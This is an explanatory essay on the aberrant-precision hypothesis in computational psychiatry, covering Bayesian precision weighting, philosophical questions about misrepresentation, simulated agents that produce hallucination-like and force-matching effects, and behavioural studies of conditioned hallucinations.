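# Aberrant precision in psychosis, autism and functional disorders, and whether precision estimates can misrepresent

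## Precision estimates and what it would mean for one to be wrong

Aberrant precision is a hypothesis in computational psychiatry, the field that tries to explain psychiatric and neurological symptoms with mathematical models of how the brain processes information. It draws on predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and corrects itself when the predictions fail. On these theories, the brain must also estimate how reliable each signal is, because a glimpse in the dark should lead to a smaller correction than a long look in daylight. This reliability is called precision. Researchers have proposed that the estimate is persistently off in psychosis, in autism and in functional disorders, where patients have symptoms such as paralysis without evidence of damage to the nervous system. If they are right, this raises the philosophical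 question of whether a precision estimate can be false and, if so, what it is false about.

### Prediction, prediction error and precision

Many causes could produce the same sensory signal, so the brain cannot identify the cause from the signal alone. In *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger describe a proposed solution in which the brain guesses the cause, predicts the signal it would produce, compares that prediction with the actual signal, and revises the guess to reduce the mismatch.

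Someone about to lift a suitcase that looks full expects it to be heavy. This expectation is the prior. The brain uses its generative model, an internal model of how its sensory signals come about, to link weight to pull and so predict the pull on the arm. If the case is empty, the pull is far weaker, and the difference between the predicted signal and the received one is the prediction error.

Precision is the inverse of variance, so the more repeated readings of a quantity scatter, the lower their precision. Readings with a variance of 4, for example, have a precision of 0.25. Priors also have a precision. Someone who packed a suitcase has a more precise expectation of its weight than someone who has only seen it.

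A signal's actual precision is the inverse of its actual variance. The precision estimate is the value the system uses. The two can differ because the brain cannot determine a signal's reliability from the signal alone and has to infer it, as Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*. According to Wiese and Metzinger, the brain can estimate precision from the variability of the samples it has received, or adjust the estimate in advance when the context leads it to expect good or bad signals.

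*Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* considers observers who have learned to expect poor vision in some setting and might use that expectation to decide how much to rely on their other senses. The expectation could persist after their vision improves, and so mislead them. *An aberrant precision account of autism* compares a misjudged precision to a badly estimated standard error in a statistical test, which can make the conclusion invalid even when the measured effect is sound.

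### The weight on a prediction error

Suppose that the prior and the sensory noise both follow bell curves. There is then an exact answer to the question of how far a prediction error should move the estimate. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, which presents a model of learning that researchers fit to people's behaviour, sets it out:

new estimate = prior + w × prediction error

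w = sensory precision / (prior precision + sensory precision)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the two curves. Multiplying bell curves adds their exponents, and in each exponent the precision scales the squared distance from the centre. The product is another bell curve, whose precision is the sum of the two precisions and whose peak is the average of prior and input, weighted by precision. The update above is that average written as a step away from the prior.

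Noise in the signal lowers the weight, and so does a firm prior. The weight depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. A sensory precision of 0.25 against a prior precision of 1 gives a weight of 0.2, and so does a sensory precision of 4 against a prior precision of 16. This is a problem for the clinical theories, because someone who relies too heavily on the senses may have an inflated sensory precision or merely a weak prior. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* describes proposals of both kinds for autism.

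Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and the signal's actual variance is 4, so its actual precision is 0.25. The right weight for the prediction error is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If the input is 10, the prediction error is also 10, and the right estimate is 2. (An input of 10 would be very rare under these assumptions, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

A system that takes the sensory precision to be 4 gives the same input a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, and arrives at 8.

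How much worse is 8 than 2? A single case cannot settle this, since the true value might happen to be 8. What matters is the average over many occasions, on which the true value varies around 0 with variance 1 and the noise has variance 4:

average squared error = (1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4

The first term is the real change that the system fails to follow, and the second is the noise that it lets in. *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways* describes the same trade-off, in which the inference tracks the noise if noisy sensations get too much weight, and the system barely responds to change if they get too little. With a weight of 0.2, the terms are 0.64 and 0.16, and the average squared error is 0.8. With a weight of 0.8, they are 0.04 and 2.56, and the error is 2.6. A system that ignored its senses and answered 0 every time would have an average error of 1, which is lower than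 the error of the system with the inflated precision estimate.

The misinformed system is also overconfident. A system estimates its expected squared error as the inverse of its final precision, which is the sum of the precisions it assumes. For the well-informed system, this estimate is 1/1.25, or 0.8, which matches its actual error. For the misinformed system, it is 1/5, or 0.2, but the actual error is 2.6, thirteen times as large.

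Such a system could detect one sign of the problem without learning the true values. Under its assumptions, its squared prediction errors should average 1.25, which is the prior's variance of 1 plus an assumed noise variance of 0.25, but they actually average 5.

### Psychosis, autism and functional disorders

The clinical hypothesis is that something of this sort goes on persistently in conditions that otherwise have little in common.

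Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and several other illnesses. Its central symptoms are hallucinations and delusions. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes hallucinations as perceptions without sensory input, and delusions as false beliefs held with strong conviction despite contrary evidence. Accounts of psychosis have placed the abnormal precision in sensory prediction errors and also in higher-level priors, which the formula weighs against each other.

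Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually brings a strong preference for sameness and repetition. According to *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism*, around 90% of autistic adults report altered sensory processing. Some people are oversensitive and some undersensitive, and autistic people can outperform others at finding a target in a cluttered picture. An unusual weighting of the senses, even if it is called "aberrant", therefore need not be worse for every task.

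Functional disorders produce real, often disabling symptoms that damage or disease in the relevant organ does not explain. In functional neurological disorder, these include paralysis, tremor, seizures and dystonia (sustained abnormal muscle contractions). Other patients mainly report persistent pain, fatigue or breathlessness. Predictive accounts suggest that an expectation of the symptom carries too much weight relative to signals from the body.

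### Faults that look alike

Suppose a healthy system receives signals with a precision of 4, estimates that precision correctly and, for an input of 10, answers 8. A patient given the same input answers 2. The patient clearly gives the senses less weight than the healthy system does, but why?

The patient's signals may be noisier than normal, with a precision of 0.25, and the estimate may match them, in which case the low weight is correct. The signals may instead be normal, with a precision of 4, while the estimate is wrong at 0.25. Or both the signals and the estimate may be normal, but the estimate is possibly misapplied, so that the prediction error gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8. Here, "wrong" means only that the estimate differs from the actual precision.

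With a prior precision of 1 throughout, the arithmetic of the worked example gives the following.

| Case | Actual sensory precision | Precision estimate | Weight applied | Answer to an input of 10 | Average squared error | Squared error the system expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noisier signals, accurate estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
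| Normal signals, wrong estimate | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Right estimate, wrongly applied | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

An experimenter cannot distinguish all three faults from the answers alone. Repeating the trial with the true value held fixed identifies the system with noisier signals, because its answers have a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the other two faulty systems. But a wrong estimate and a misapplied one produce the same answer on every trial. They differ only in how much error the system expects, so an experimenter would need confidence reports or a direct measure of the estimate to distinguish them. Confidence reports would work only if confidence depends on the estimate and not on the weight the system applied.

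Misapplied estimates raise a further problem. Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013), in *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception*, object to a proposal that autistic perception might differ in how beliefs and sensory information combine. They point out that probability theory allows only one way to combine the two, which is to multiply them according to Bayes' theorem. A misapplied estimate is therefore a departure from the Bayesian model, which has no parameter for it. Researchers who fit such a model to a patient with this fault will tend to find an unusual prior or an unusual sensory precision, because those are the only parameters that can reflect the fault.

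Research on ordinary perception has met the same problem. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* built model observers that could be suboptimal because of miscalibrated assumptions about the sensory signal, approximate computation or added randomness. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* argues that several earlier reports of suboptimal perception could not separate a wrong strategy from an imprecisely executed one. *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* used separate parameters for the actual noise and the assumed noise. When the model was fitted to published data on perceptual decisions, the actual noise came out higher than the assumed noise, at least in the conditions of intermediate difficulty, where the fit was most reliable. Some mismatch between the two may therefore be common in perception and not a sign of illness.

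Better experiments can remove part of this ambiguity. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, asked when researchers can use behaviour to infer an observer's prior, sensory encoding and loss function (the penalty the observer attaches to errors of different sizes). They proved that with a single, low level of sensory noise, different pairs of prior and loss function fit the same behaviour equally well. Varying the noise removes the ambiguity for almost all models. They tested this on existing data from people who reproduced the orientation of striped patches shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at one duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, too little to choose between them. With the same number of trials from two very different durations, the gap could exceed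 20. Some models, including a standard one for judging time intervals, remain ambiguous even when the noise varies.

This is encouraging, but it does not yet answer the clinical question. The analysis by Hahn and colleagues has no separate term for the noise an observer assumes, which is the quantity at issue when someone attributes a symptom to aberrant precision. Without a way to measure that quantity, the explanation can become circular. Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026) are sympathetic to precision accounts, but in *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* they warn that the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers infer precision from symptoms alone. They look to model fitting, brain responses and pupil size for independent evidence, but concede that no single biomarker measures precision directly.

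### Correctness conditions, misrepresentation and malfunction

Suppose an experiment did show that a patient's precision estimate differed from the actual precision. Would the estimate be false in the way a belief or a map can be false?

A car might stop on the motorway because its tank is empty, even though the fuel gauge reads half full. It might also stop because a blocked fuel line keeps fuel from the engine, while the gauge correctly reads half full. Only the first case involves a misrepresentation. The gauge's reading has a correctness condition, which is something that must be the case for the reading to be accurate. A reading of half full is accurate if the tank is half full. A state that has such a condition and fails to meet it is a misrepresentation. The blocked fuel line is a malfunction, because it does not do what it is supposed to do, but it has no correctness condition and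 so cannot misrepresent anything.

The same part can also both malfunction and misrepresent, or do either without the other. A fuel gauge whose needle is stuck at the halfway mark is broken, but it reads correctly whenever the tank is half full. A working gauge may read low when the car is on a steep slope, because the fuel has pooled away from the float. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that physical objects have no colours. Colour experience would then misrepresent them in the same way every time, even though everyone's eyes were working properly. In the hollow-mask illusion, people see the inside of a mask as an ordinary convex face because they rely on the prior that faces are convex, which is normally right.

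The needle's function plausibly gives it a correctness condition. Many philosophers, including Fred Dretske, whose theory Stich summarises, have tried to extend this account to brain states.

There are three possible explanations for the patient who answers 2. The signals may be noisier and the low precision estimate accurate, the estimate may be wrong, or the estimate may be right but wrongly applied. All three assume that something in the brain represents precision. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) describes precision in the brain as gain, a kind of volume control on the cells that signal prediction errors. A volume setting can be uncomfortably high or too high for the room, but it is much less obvious that it can be inaccurate. Two researchers could therefore agree on every equation above and still disagree about whether the gain on a neuron represents precision or only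 controls how strongly the neuron's signals affect later processing.

### From an error to a self-representation

There is a short argument from the clinical hypothesis to the conclusion that the brain represents itself. Aberrant precision is an error in which the brain treats a signal as more or less reliable than it is. An estimate can be wrong only if there is a way for it to be right, so a precision estimate must have a correctness condition, and the obvious candidate is that it matches the signal's actual precision. The signals are the brain's own sensory inputs and prediction errors, so this condition concerns the brain itself, and a brain with aberrant precision has misrepresented itself. Only something that represents itself can misrepresent itself, so brains that estimate precision have a form of self-representation, which goes wrong in psychosis, autism and functional disorders.

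Each step is open to challenge. The premise that aberrant precision is an error is false for any patient whose signals really are noisier. It also seems to conflict with part of the theory it comes from. Friston and Parr describe psychopathology as false inference, with hallucinations as the detection of something absent and neglect as the failure to detect something present. Yet they also cite the complete class theorems, which researchers have widely read as showing that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. On that reading, they advise clinicians to ask what a patient must be predicting for the behaviour to make sense, rather than how it is suboptimal. The two positions are compatible, since faultless reasoning from a false assumption yields false conclusions, as the hollow mask demonstrates. But then the error must lie entirely in the assumption, and calling the patient's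 inference optimal doesn't show whether that assumption is true.

The fact that a precision estimate can go wrong also does not show, without further argument, that it has a correctness condition. A blocked pipe has gone wrong but is not false, and a neuron's gain might likewise go wrong without being false.

Self-representation in the full sense would require a state to represent something as the system's own, and a state can depend on something inside a system without doing that. The relevant facts may not always be inside the system, either. When a driver looks at the road through fog, most of the noise in the visual signal comes from the fog, so a driver who trusts that signal too much may be mistaken about the weather rather than about their own vision.

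## Simulations that produce symptoms by changing a precision value

Researchers cannot yet measure a patient's precision estimate directly, but in a computer simulation they can set it and observe how an artificial agent responds. Such simulations have produced agents that hear a sound in silence, fail to move, or infer that something is pushing against their hand.

### How the simulated agents work

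Each simulation needs two sets of equations. The first describes a small world that produces sensory signals and adds random noise to them. The second is the agent's generative model, which assumes certain causes for the signals and a certain amount of noise. The agent has no access to the first set, so it weights its prediction errors by the noise it assumes, not the actual noise.

Many of these models have several levels. The higher levels predict slower regularities, such as the order of sounds in a song, and supply the priors for the levels below. Each level has its own precision estimate, so a researcher can lower the precision of the agent's expectations without changing the precision of its sensory input, or the reverse. The simulations of hearing, eye movement and touch described here give precisions as natural logarithms. Each unit is a factor of about 2.7, so a fall of four units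 makes a precision about 55 times smaller.

Some agents also move, by a process called active inference. The agent predicts the signals its muscles and joints would send if its arm were moving, and reflexes then move the arm until the signals match the prediction.

The researcher chooses both the noise in the simulated world and the agent's estimate of it, so any mismatch between them is built in. A successful simulation shows that such a mismatch could produce the symptom, but not that patients have the mismatch.

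### Missing chirps and hidden targets

Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, applied this method to hearing, eye movements and touch.

In the hearing simulation, the agent listens to synthetic birdsong. A slow process shapes the song as a whole and steers a faster one, which sets the pitch and loudness of each chirp. The agent has to infer both processes from the sound. Its log precision is 2 for the sensory signals and 16 for the high level that predicts the order and timing of the chirps. Both values match the noise that the researchers put into the song. When they leave out the last three chirps, the agent produces a large prediction error at the first gap. It also briefly "hears" a chirp there, at the right moment but too low in pitch.

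The researchers then lower the high-level log precision from 16 to 2 without changing the song. The agent now misses the third chirp, which was already the hardest to predict, and responds less strongly to the gap. Its prediction errors for the chirp and for the gap become almost equally large. In people with schizophrenia, the brain's responses to expected and unexpected sounds also differ less than usual. The simulation suggests that this may be because patients fail to expect the ordinary sounds, so that every sound is mildly surprising, rather than because they fail to register the unexpected ones.

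To produce a hallucination, the researchers also lower the sensory log precision from 2 to −2, as if the system were compensating for its weak expectations. The sound can then no longer constrain the agent's predictions. The agent hears a song with roughly the right tempo but the wrong pitch and structure, and keeps hearing it after the real song has ended. Adams and colleagues compare this to hallucinations in psychiatric syndromes with a physical cause. They suspect that the voices heard in schizophrenia also involve a failure to discount the effects of one's own inner speech.

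The eye-movement simulation models smooth pursuit, the movement people use to follow a moving target. Patients with schizophrenia do this less well, especially when the target passes behind something. The simulated agent follows a target that swings from side to side, and its high level predicts that the rhythm will continue. When the researchers lower the log precision of that level from −1 to −1.25, the agent still follows a visible target normally, but its gaze falls further behind while the target is hidden and at one point has to jump to catch up. However, if the target suddenly reverses, the altered agent follows it slightly better than the healthy one because it relies less on the rhythm. Patients show a small advantage of the same kind.

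The two eye-movement results are more persuasive together than either is alone, because sedation or poor motivation could make someone's tracking worse but would not easily make it better when the target moves unexpectedly.

We can learn little about patients from the size of these changes. The change that weakened the birdsong agent's expectations reduced a precision by a factor of more than a million, while the change that disturbed eye movements reduced one by only 22%. Nobody had measured either precision in a patient, so the researchers could choose whatever value produced the effect.

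### A voice in a conversation

The birdsong agent only listens, but many people who hear voices also talk to them. Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, therefore built an agent that takes turns in a conversation. At each step it speaks or listens, while its surroundings alternate between sound and silence. It has to infer whether it is listening to a voice and which plan (a sequence of speaking and listening) it is following. If it infers a plan that has it listening now, it expects to hear a voice.

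The researchers varied the agent's likelihood precision, its estimate of how reliably sound indicates a voice and silence indicates no voice. At a value of 0.7 on the model's scale, the agent inferred correctly at every step. At 0.525 it was unsure whether a voice was present at two of the silent steps, and at 0.3 it confidently inferred a voice at both.

In these simulations, low likelihood precision was necessary for hallucinations but not sufficient. An agent with six available plans did not hallucinate even at a precision of 0.3, although it failed to hear its own voice at one step. When the researchers deleted the plan it had been following, leaving five, and kept the same low precision, it heard a voice at the third step. It had correctly inferred from its own speech movements that it was speaking at the second step but not at the third. The only plausible remaining plans consistent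 with this involved listening to someone at the third step, so the agent expected a voice, and it gave the silence too little weight to correct that expectation. Raising the agent's confidence in its plans could also produce an extra hallucination, but only when likelihood precision was already low.

If something like this happens in people, two patients could have the same faulty precision estimate and only one of them hear voices. *Hallucinations both in and out of context*, a later paper in the same line of work, suggests that a person might have an unusual model of how events follow one another for a long time, with no visible effect until their likelihood precision drops. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* notes that the agent's parameters do not carry over from one trial to the next, so the model cannot represent how psychosis gradually develops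 or becomes chronic. It also describes the model as only one of several possible routes to a hallucination.

Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, extends the approach to two people, one of whom takes on the other's delusion. When they have little reliable information from outside, each gives more weight to the other. Past a tipping point their beliefs merge, and they can stay merged after the original trigger has gone. The merged state occupied 17.8% to 23.4% of the parameter combinations tried, and Beasley offers this as a reason why the condition is rare. But nobody knows how real pairs of people are distributed over those combinations, so the percentage is very weak evidence of how common the condition should be. The equation behind the simulation also describes many other kinds of tipping point, as Beasley acknowledges, and it involves precision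 only through the interpretation of its terms.

Beasley's survey of earlier work links hallucinations to sensory precision that is too high, but the birdsong agent and the conversation agent both hallucinated when it was too low. Modellers can thus agree that aberrant precision causes hallucinations but disagree about whether the precision is too high or too low.

### The force-matching task

The touch simulation reproduces an experiment in which patients with schizophrenia did better than healthy people.

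The experiment was prompted by quarrels in which two children trade blows and each insists that the other hit harder. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's finger. A machine began the exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The researchers asked each person to press back exactly as hard as the other had, but the force rose by an average of 38% on each turn.

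To find out why, the experimenters tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the participant then tried to reproduce that force on the same finger. In one condition, participants pressed on the finger with their right hand, through a force sensor, and in the other they moved a joystick that controlled the motor. They pressed much too hard with the hand but were far more accurate with the joystick. A force apparently feels weaker when people produce it by pressing on themselves.

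In 2005 the group compared 19 patients with schizophrenia and 19 healthy volunteers. The excess made up 43.5% of the volunteers' force, but only 27.5% of the patients' force. For a target of 1 newton, the volunteers would have produced about 1.8 newtons and the patients about 1.4. With the joystick, the two groups did not differ significantly. Nearly all the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, but their dose did not correlate with their attenuation.

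Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) point out in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that long illness and medication are unlikely to explain a result in which the patients are the more accurate group.

### An opposing force that is not there

Brown and colleagues built an agent to explain this result, and Adams and colleagues used the same model. The agent can press on itself, and something else can press on it. Its muscles and joints register only the force it produces itself, while its sense of touch registers the total of that force and any external force. The agent therefore has to compare the two senses to work out where the force is coming from.

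In active inference, an agent starts a movement by predicting the signals of a moving limb while the limb is still. If the agent gave its senses their usual weight, they would correct the prediction and the limb would not move. The agent therefore has to lower its sensory precision estimate while it acts. Brown and colleagues use this to explain sensory attenuation, the reduced influence of sensory signals during one's own movement. One parameter in their model controls how far the estimate falls as the agent presses harder, and it is set to 6 in the healthy agent.

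A lower precision estimate makes the agent less certain how strong its own force is. Brown and colleagues assume that people report the lower end of their 90% confidence interval rather than their best estimate, so a wider interval makes a force feel weaker. When the researchers match an external force to that lower end, the agent's own force is larger than the external one, as in healthy people. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because the agent's best estimates of its own force and of an equal external force are similar.

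To remove attenuation, the researchers reduced the parameter from 6 to 2. Sensory signals then outweighed the prediction, and the agent's movement was strongly suppressed. They compare this to catatonia, in which people can hold one posture for a long time. To restore movement, they raised the log precision at the higher levels by four units. The agent then pressed normally and perceived its own force almost correctly, much as the patients did, but it also inferred an external force pushing back whenever it pressed.

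This false inference follows from how the agent moves. Its reflexes act only while the force sensed in its muscles is lower than it predicts, so a movement always involves a shortfall. The healthy agent gives this shortfall little weight. The altered agent treats both its prediction and its sensations as highly precise, and it can reconcile them only by inferring that something is opposing the movement.

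Brown and colleagues liken this to delusions in which patients attribute their own actions to an outside force. The resemblance is partial, because such patients typically feel that something is moving them, whereas the agent infers that something is resisting it. The researchers are tempted to link the opposing force to paranoia, but concede that this stretches the argument. They predicted that patients with functional movement disorders would also lack the force-matching illusion, and *A Bayesian Account of the Sensory-Motor Interactions Underlying Symptoms of Tourette Syndrome* reports reduced attenuation in that group.

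### Forward models and self-tickling

An older explanation of the same results does not need a precision estimate. In this account, the brain sends a copy of each motor command to a forward model, which predicts what the movement will feel like. The brain then uses the prediction to weaken the sensation. Patients with schizophrenia would match forces more accurately because their predictions are poor or their brains use them less.

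Much of the support comes from studies of tickling. People can hardly tickle themselves, and they rate their own touch as less ticklish and less intense than the same touch from someone else. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues delayed the touch that a person's movement produced, or rotated it relative to the movement. The attenuation of the sensation changed with the size of the delay or rotation, as expected if the brain predicts what it should feel and when. Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022), in *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, add that patients with hallucinations or delusions of control often perceive their own touch as if it came from outside.

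Brown and colleagues object that forward-model theories attribute weak sensations to small prediction errors, even though a prediction error is not a perception. They also cite experiments in which people felt an experimenter's touches less strongly while moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before moving. A forward model could not have predicted those touches from the motor command.

Some of that evidence may concern a different process. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, accept that movement dampens touch in the moving part of the body without any prediction. In the force-matching task, however, the finger in which touch is dampened is at rest. To test whether activity in the pressing finger could explain the dampening, they analysed an experiment in which a machine passed force from one finger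 to the other, either doubled, halved or unchanged. The dampening was almost the same in all three conditions, even though the pressing finger had to work much harder in some than in others.

The joystick result is also a problem for Brown and colleagues, who propose that attenuation affects the whole sensory channel during a movement. People also move their hand to operate a joystick, yet the force on the other finger does not feel noticeably weaker. The model might explain this if the brain treats the motor's force as external, but then it is less clear why people should also attenuate external touches while they move.

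Brown and colleagues describe attenuation as attending away from one's own movements, but Shergill and colleagues had already rejected attention as an explanation, because their participants' whole task was to judge the force. Brown and colleagues can reply that the precision estimate in their model falls automatically with movement, whatever the person is trying to attend to.

Asimakidou and colleagues provide a more direct test of Brown and colleagues' prediction that people should be worse at detecting and distinguishing sensations they produce themselves. Brown and colleagues cite some experiments with that result. Asimakidou and colleagues gave 100 healthy people pairs of taps on a finger and asked which tap was stronger. When participants triggered one of the taps themselves, it felt weaker, but they distinguished the taps as well as when both came from outside. Participants with more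 psychosis-like experiences and beliefs showed less attenuation, which fits the patient results, but they were also worse at distinguishing taps when one was self-produced. If attenuation worked by making touch less precise, people who attenuate less should have been better at this.

This is evidence against the prediction, but not necessarily against a lowered precision estimate. A lowered estimate reduces the weight on the signal and on its noise by the same factor, so two forces can feel weaker but remain just as easy to tell apart. They would be harder to tell apart only if noise came from some other source.

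The forward-model explanation has a similar difficulty. Valè and colleagues assume that the brain's predictions are themselves noisy, which should make self-produced touch more variable. They found this extra variability in every force-matching group they examined that had also used a joystick or slider, but there was no general loss of precision in the tapping experiment. Attenuation in that experiment was only about 0.1 to 0.2 newtons for a 2-newton tap, so the added noise may have been too small to detect.

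In a reanalysis, Valè and colleagues estimated that healthy controls produced 1.71 times as much force with the hand as with the joystick, and patients with schizophrenia 1.37 times as much. The interval for the difference only just excluded zero. Even if the difference is real, it does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a poor forward model and a failure to lower sensory precision would both make the ratio lower in patients.

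### Which agent has the wrong estimate?

In the birdsong simulation, the altered agent is clearly wrong because its precision estimates, unlike the healthy agent's, do not match the noise in the song.

In the eye-movement simulation, however, even the healthy agent has the wrong sensory precision. The sensory signals have an actual log precision of 16, but the agent assumes a value of 3, so it treats them as more than 400,000 times noisier than they are. It still follows the target well. Both agents make this error, and they differ only in how much weight they give to the expected rhythm.

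In the touch simulation, the sensory signals do not become noisier when the agent moves, but the healthy agent treats them as less precise because otherwise it could not move. The philosopher Wanja Wiese has argued from cases like this that action depends on misrepresentation. The agent that fails to attenuate estimates sensory precision more accurately during movement and also perceives its own force more accurately, yet it develops the delusion.

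Brown and colleagues add that the deluded agent's inferences are optimal from its own point of view. If anything about the agent got worse, it was the precision of its high-level predictions, which the researchers raised to get it moving again. But those predictions are about the agent's own movement, and the agent makes them true by moving, so it is hard to say what their correct precision would be. If patients with schizophrenia really do lower their sensory precision less than healthy people when they move, the healthy people may be the ones whose estimate is wrong.

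## Behavioural experiments on hallucinations and delusions

Researchers have to infer a real person's precision estimates from behaviour alone, unlike those of a simulated agent. They write a model of how people learn and decide, with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer searches for the parameter values that make the person's responses most probable.

### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

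Many studies of psychosis use a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter, in which a person has beliefs at three levels. Suppose a picture often appears with a faint tone. The first level is about whether there is a tone on this trial, the second is about how reliably the picture comes with a tone, and the third is about volatility, or how fast that relationship changes.

The second-level belief has a mean, which gives the probability of a tone (p), and a variance, which gives the person's uncertainty. The filter updates both on every trial:

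predicted variance = old variance + exp(κ × expected volatility + ω)

new variance = 1 / (1/predicted variance + p(1 − p))

new belief = old belief + new variance × (outcome − p)

The outcome is 1 for a tone and 0 for no tone. Beliefs are in log-odds, so a belief of 0 means an even chance of a tone. ω sets the baseline amount of uncertainty that builds up between trials, and κ sets how much expected volatility adds to it.

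Two hypothetical people both start with an even chance of a tone and a variance of 0.5. One expects little change, so the first equation adds only 0.1 to the variance, while the other expects a lot, so it adds 2. After a single tone, the first person puts the probability of another at 56% and the second puts it at 68%. Expecting change makes the prior less precise, so the prediction error gets more weight.

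Expected volatility rises when outcomes are more surprising than expected given the person's uncertainty. It starts from an initial value, which researchers can also estimate. Finally, a response model converts the beliefs into button presses, with some randomness. Researchers usually specify in advance which parameter values are plausible, so someone whose responses are uninformative gets an estimate close to the value the researchers considered most plausible.

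### Hearing tones that are not there

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used the filter to study laboratory-induced hallucinations. Participants reported whether they heard a tone in white noise while they saw a checkerboard. The researchers first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, they often played the tone with the checkerboard at first, then increasingly made it fainter or left it out. They counted any report of a tone when none was played as a conditioned hallucination.

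The 59 participants formed four groups of 14 or 15. Two groups had a psychotic illness, and only one of these heard voices. The other two had no diagnosis, but one heard voices every day. This design separates the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill.

All four groups reported some tones that were not there. The people who heard voices, whether or not they were ill, reported these tones more often and with more confidence. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally detect it a quarter of the time. Brain areas that respond to tones were also more active during these false reports than when participants correctly reported no tone, which suggests that they did hear something.

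The researchers then estimated a parameter, ν, for the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence. The evidence gets a share of 1/(1 + ν), so the two count equally when ν is 1. Suppose the checkerboard leads someone to expect a tone with a probability of 0.7, and there is no evidence of one. With a ν of 1, they believe there was a tone with a probability of 0.35. With a ν of 3, the probability is 0.525, so they think a tone more likely than not. The estimated ν was higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis.

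Their prior may not be weighted too heavily, though. Powers and colleagues also found that the people who heard voices were worse at telling tones from noise. Someone with noisier hearing should rely more on expectation, so a high ν would be correct for them. The difference in false reports remained when the researchers adjusted for each person's detection threshold, but a threshold doesn't measure how noisy a person takes their own hearing to be.

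Later studies have mostly replicated the main result in larger samples. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) compared 249 people who had hallucinations with 209 who did not. False reports were more closely related to how often people had hallucinated recently than to how often they had at their worst. When 40 of those with hallucinations repeated the task later, changes in their false reports and prior weighting correlated with changes in how often they hallucinated. The weighting is therefore not simply a fixed trait, but these results do not show that it causes hallucinations, since people who have recently heard many voices may come to expect sounds.

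Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a preregistered version online with 447 people from the general population. Participants saw either spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences reported more false tones, were more confident in them and had a higher ν. But the effects were small. A questionnaire score one standard deviation higher went with a ν about an eighth of a standard deviation higher.

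More anxious people showed the opposite pattern, reporting fewer false tones and having a lower ν, even though they tended to report more hallucination-like experiences. Fear of spiders did not affect ν. Among people who saw spiders, the more fearful seemed to report more false tones early on and fewer later, perhaps because they learned and unlearned the association faster. Martin and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, because they had expected fear to raise or lower false reports throughout.

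### More willing to say yes

In an older line of research, researchers ask people whether they can hear a voice in noise. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes noise with a voice from noise without one, from response bias, which is how readily the person says yes in either case. A person who says yes readily has a liberal bias.

*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants in total. Hallucinations and hallucination-like experiences were associated with a more liberal response bias, by 0.56 standard deviations overall and 0.88 in patients. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find no effect or the reverse. Sensitivity was slightly lower, by 0.17 standard deviations, in people without a diagnosis who reported such experiences. Estimated sensitivity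 was higher in patients, but this estimate came from only a few small studies and was compatible with no difference.

A strong expectation of hearing a voice would produce a liberal bias, but so would a habit of saying "yes" when unsure. Powers and colleagues argue that the difference lies in perception, because their model's parameter for decision noise did not differ between groups. However, decision noise measures how random the answers are, so a consistent preference for "yes" need not raise it.

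In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested vision and hearing in more than 800 adolescents and young adults, many of them at high risk of psychosis. Participants looked at upside-down faces in stark black and white and listened to distorted speech. Those who reported more faces also tended to report more speech, with a correlation of 0.33. A score combining the two correlated at 0.23 with clinicians' ratings of symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. When the researchers controlled for the other symptoms, only perceptual ones such as hallucinations predicted the score.

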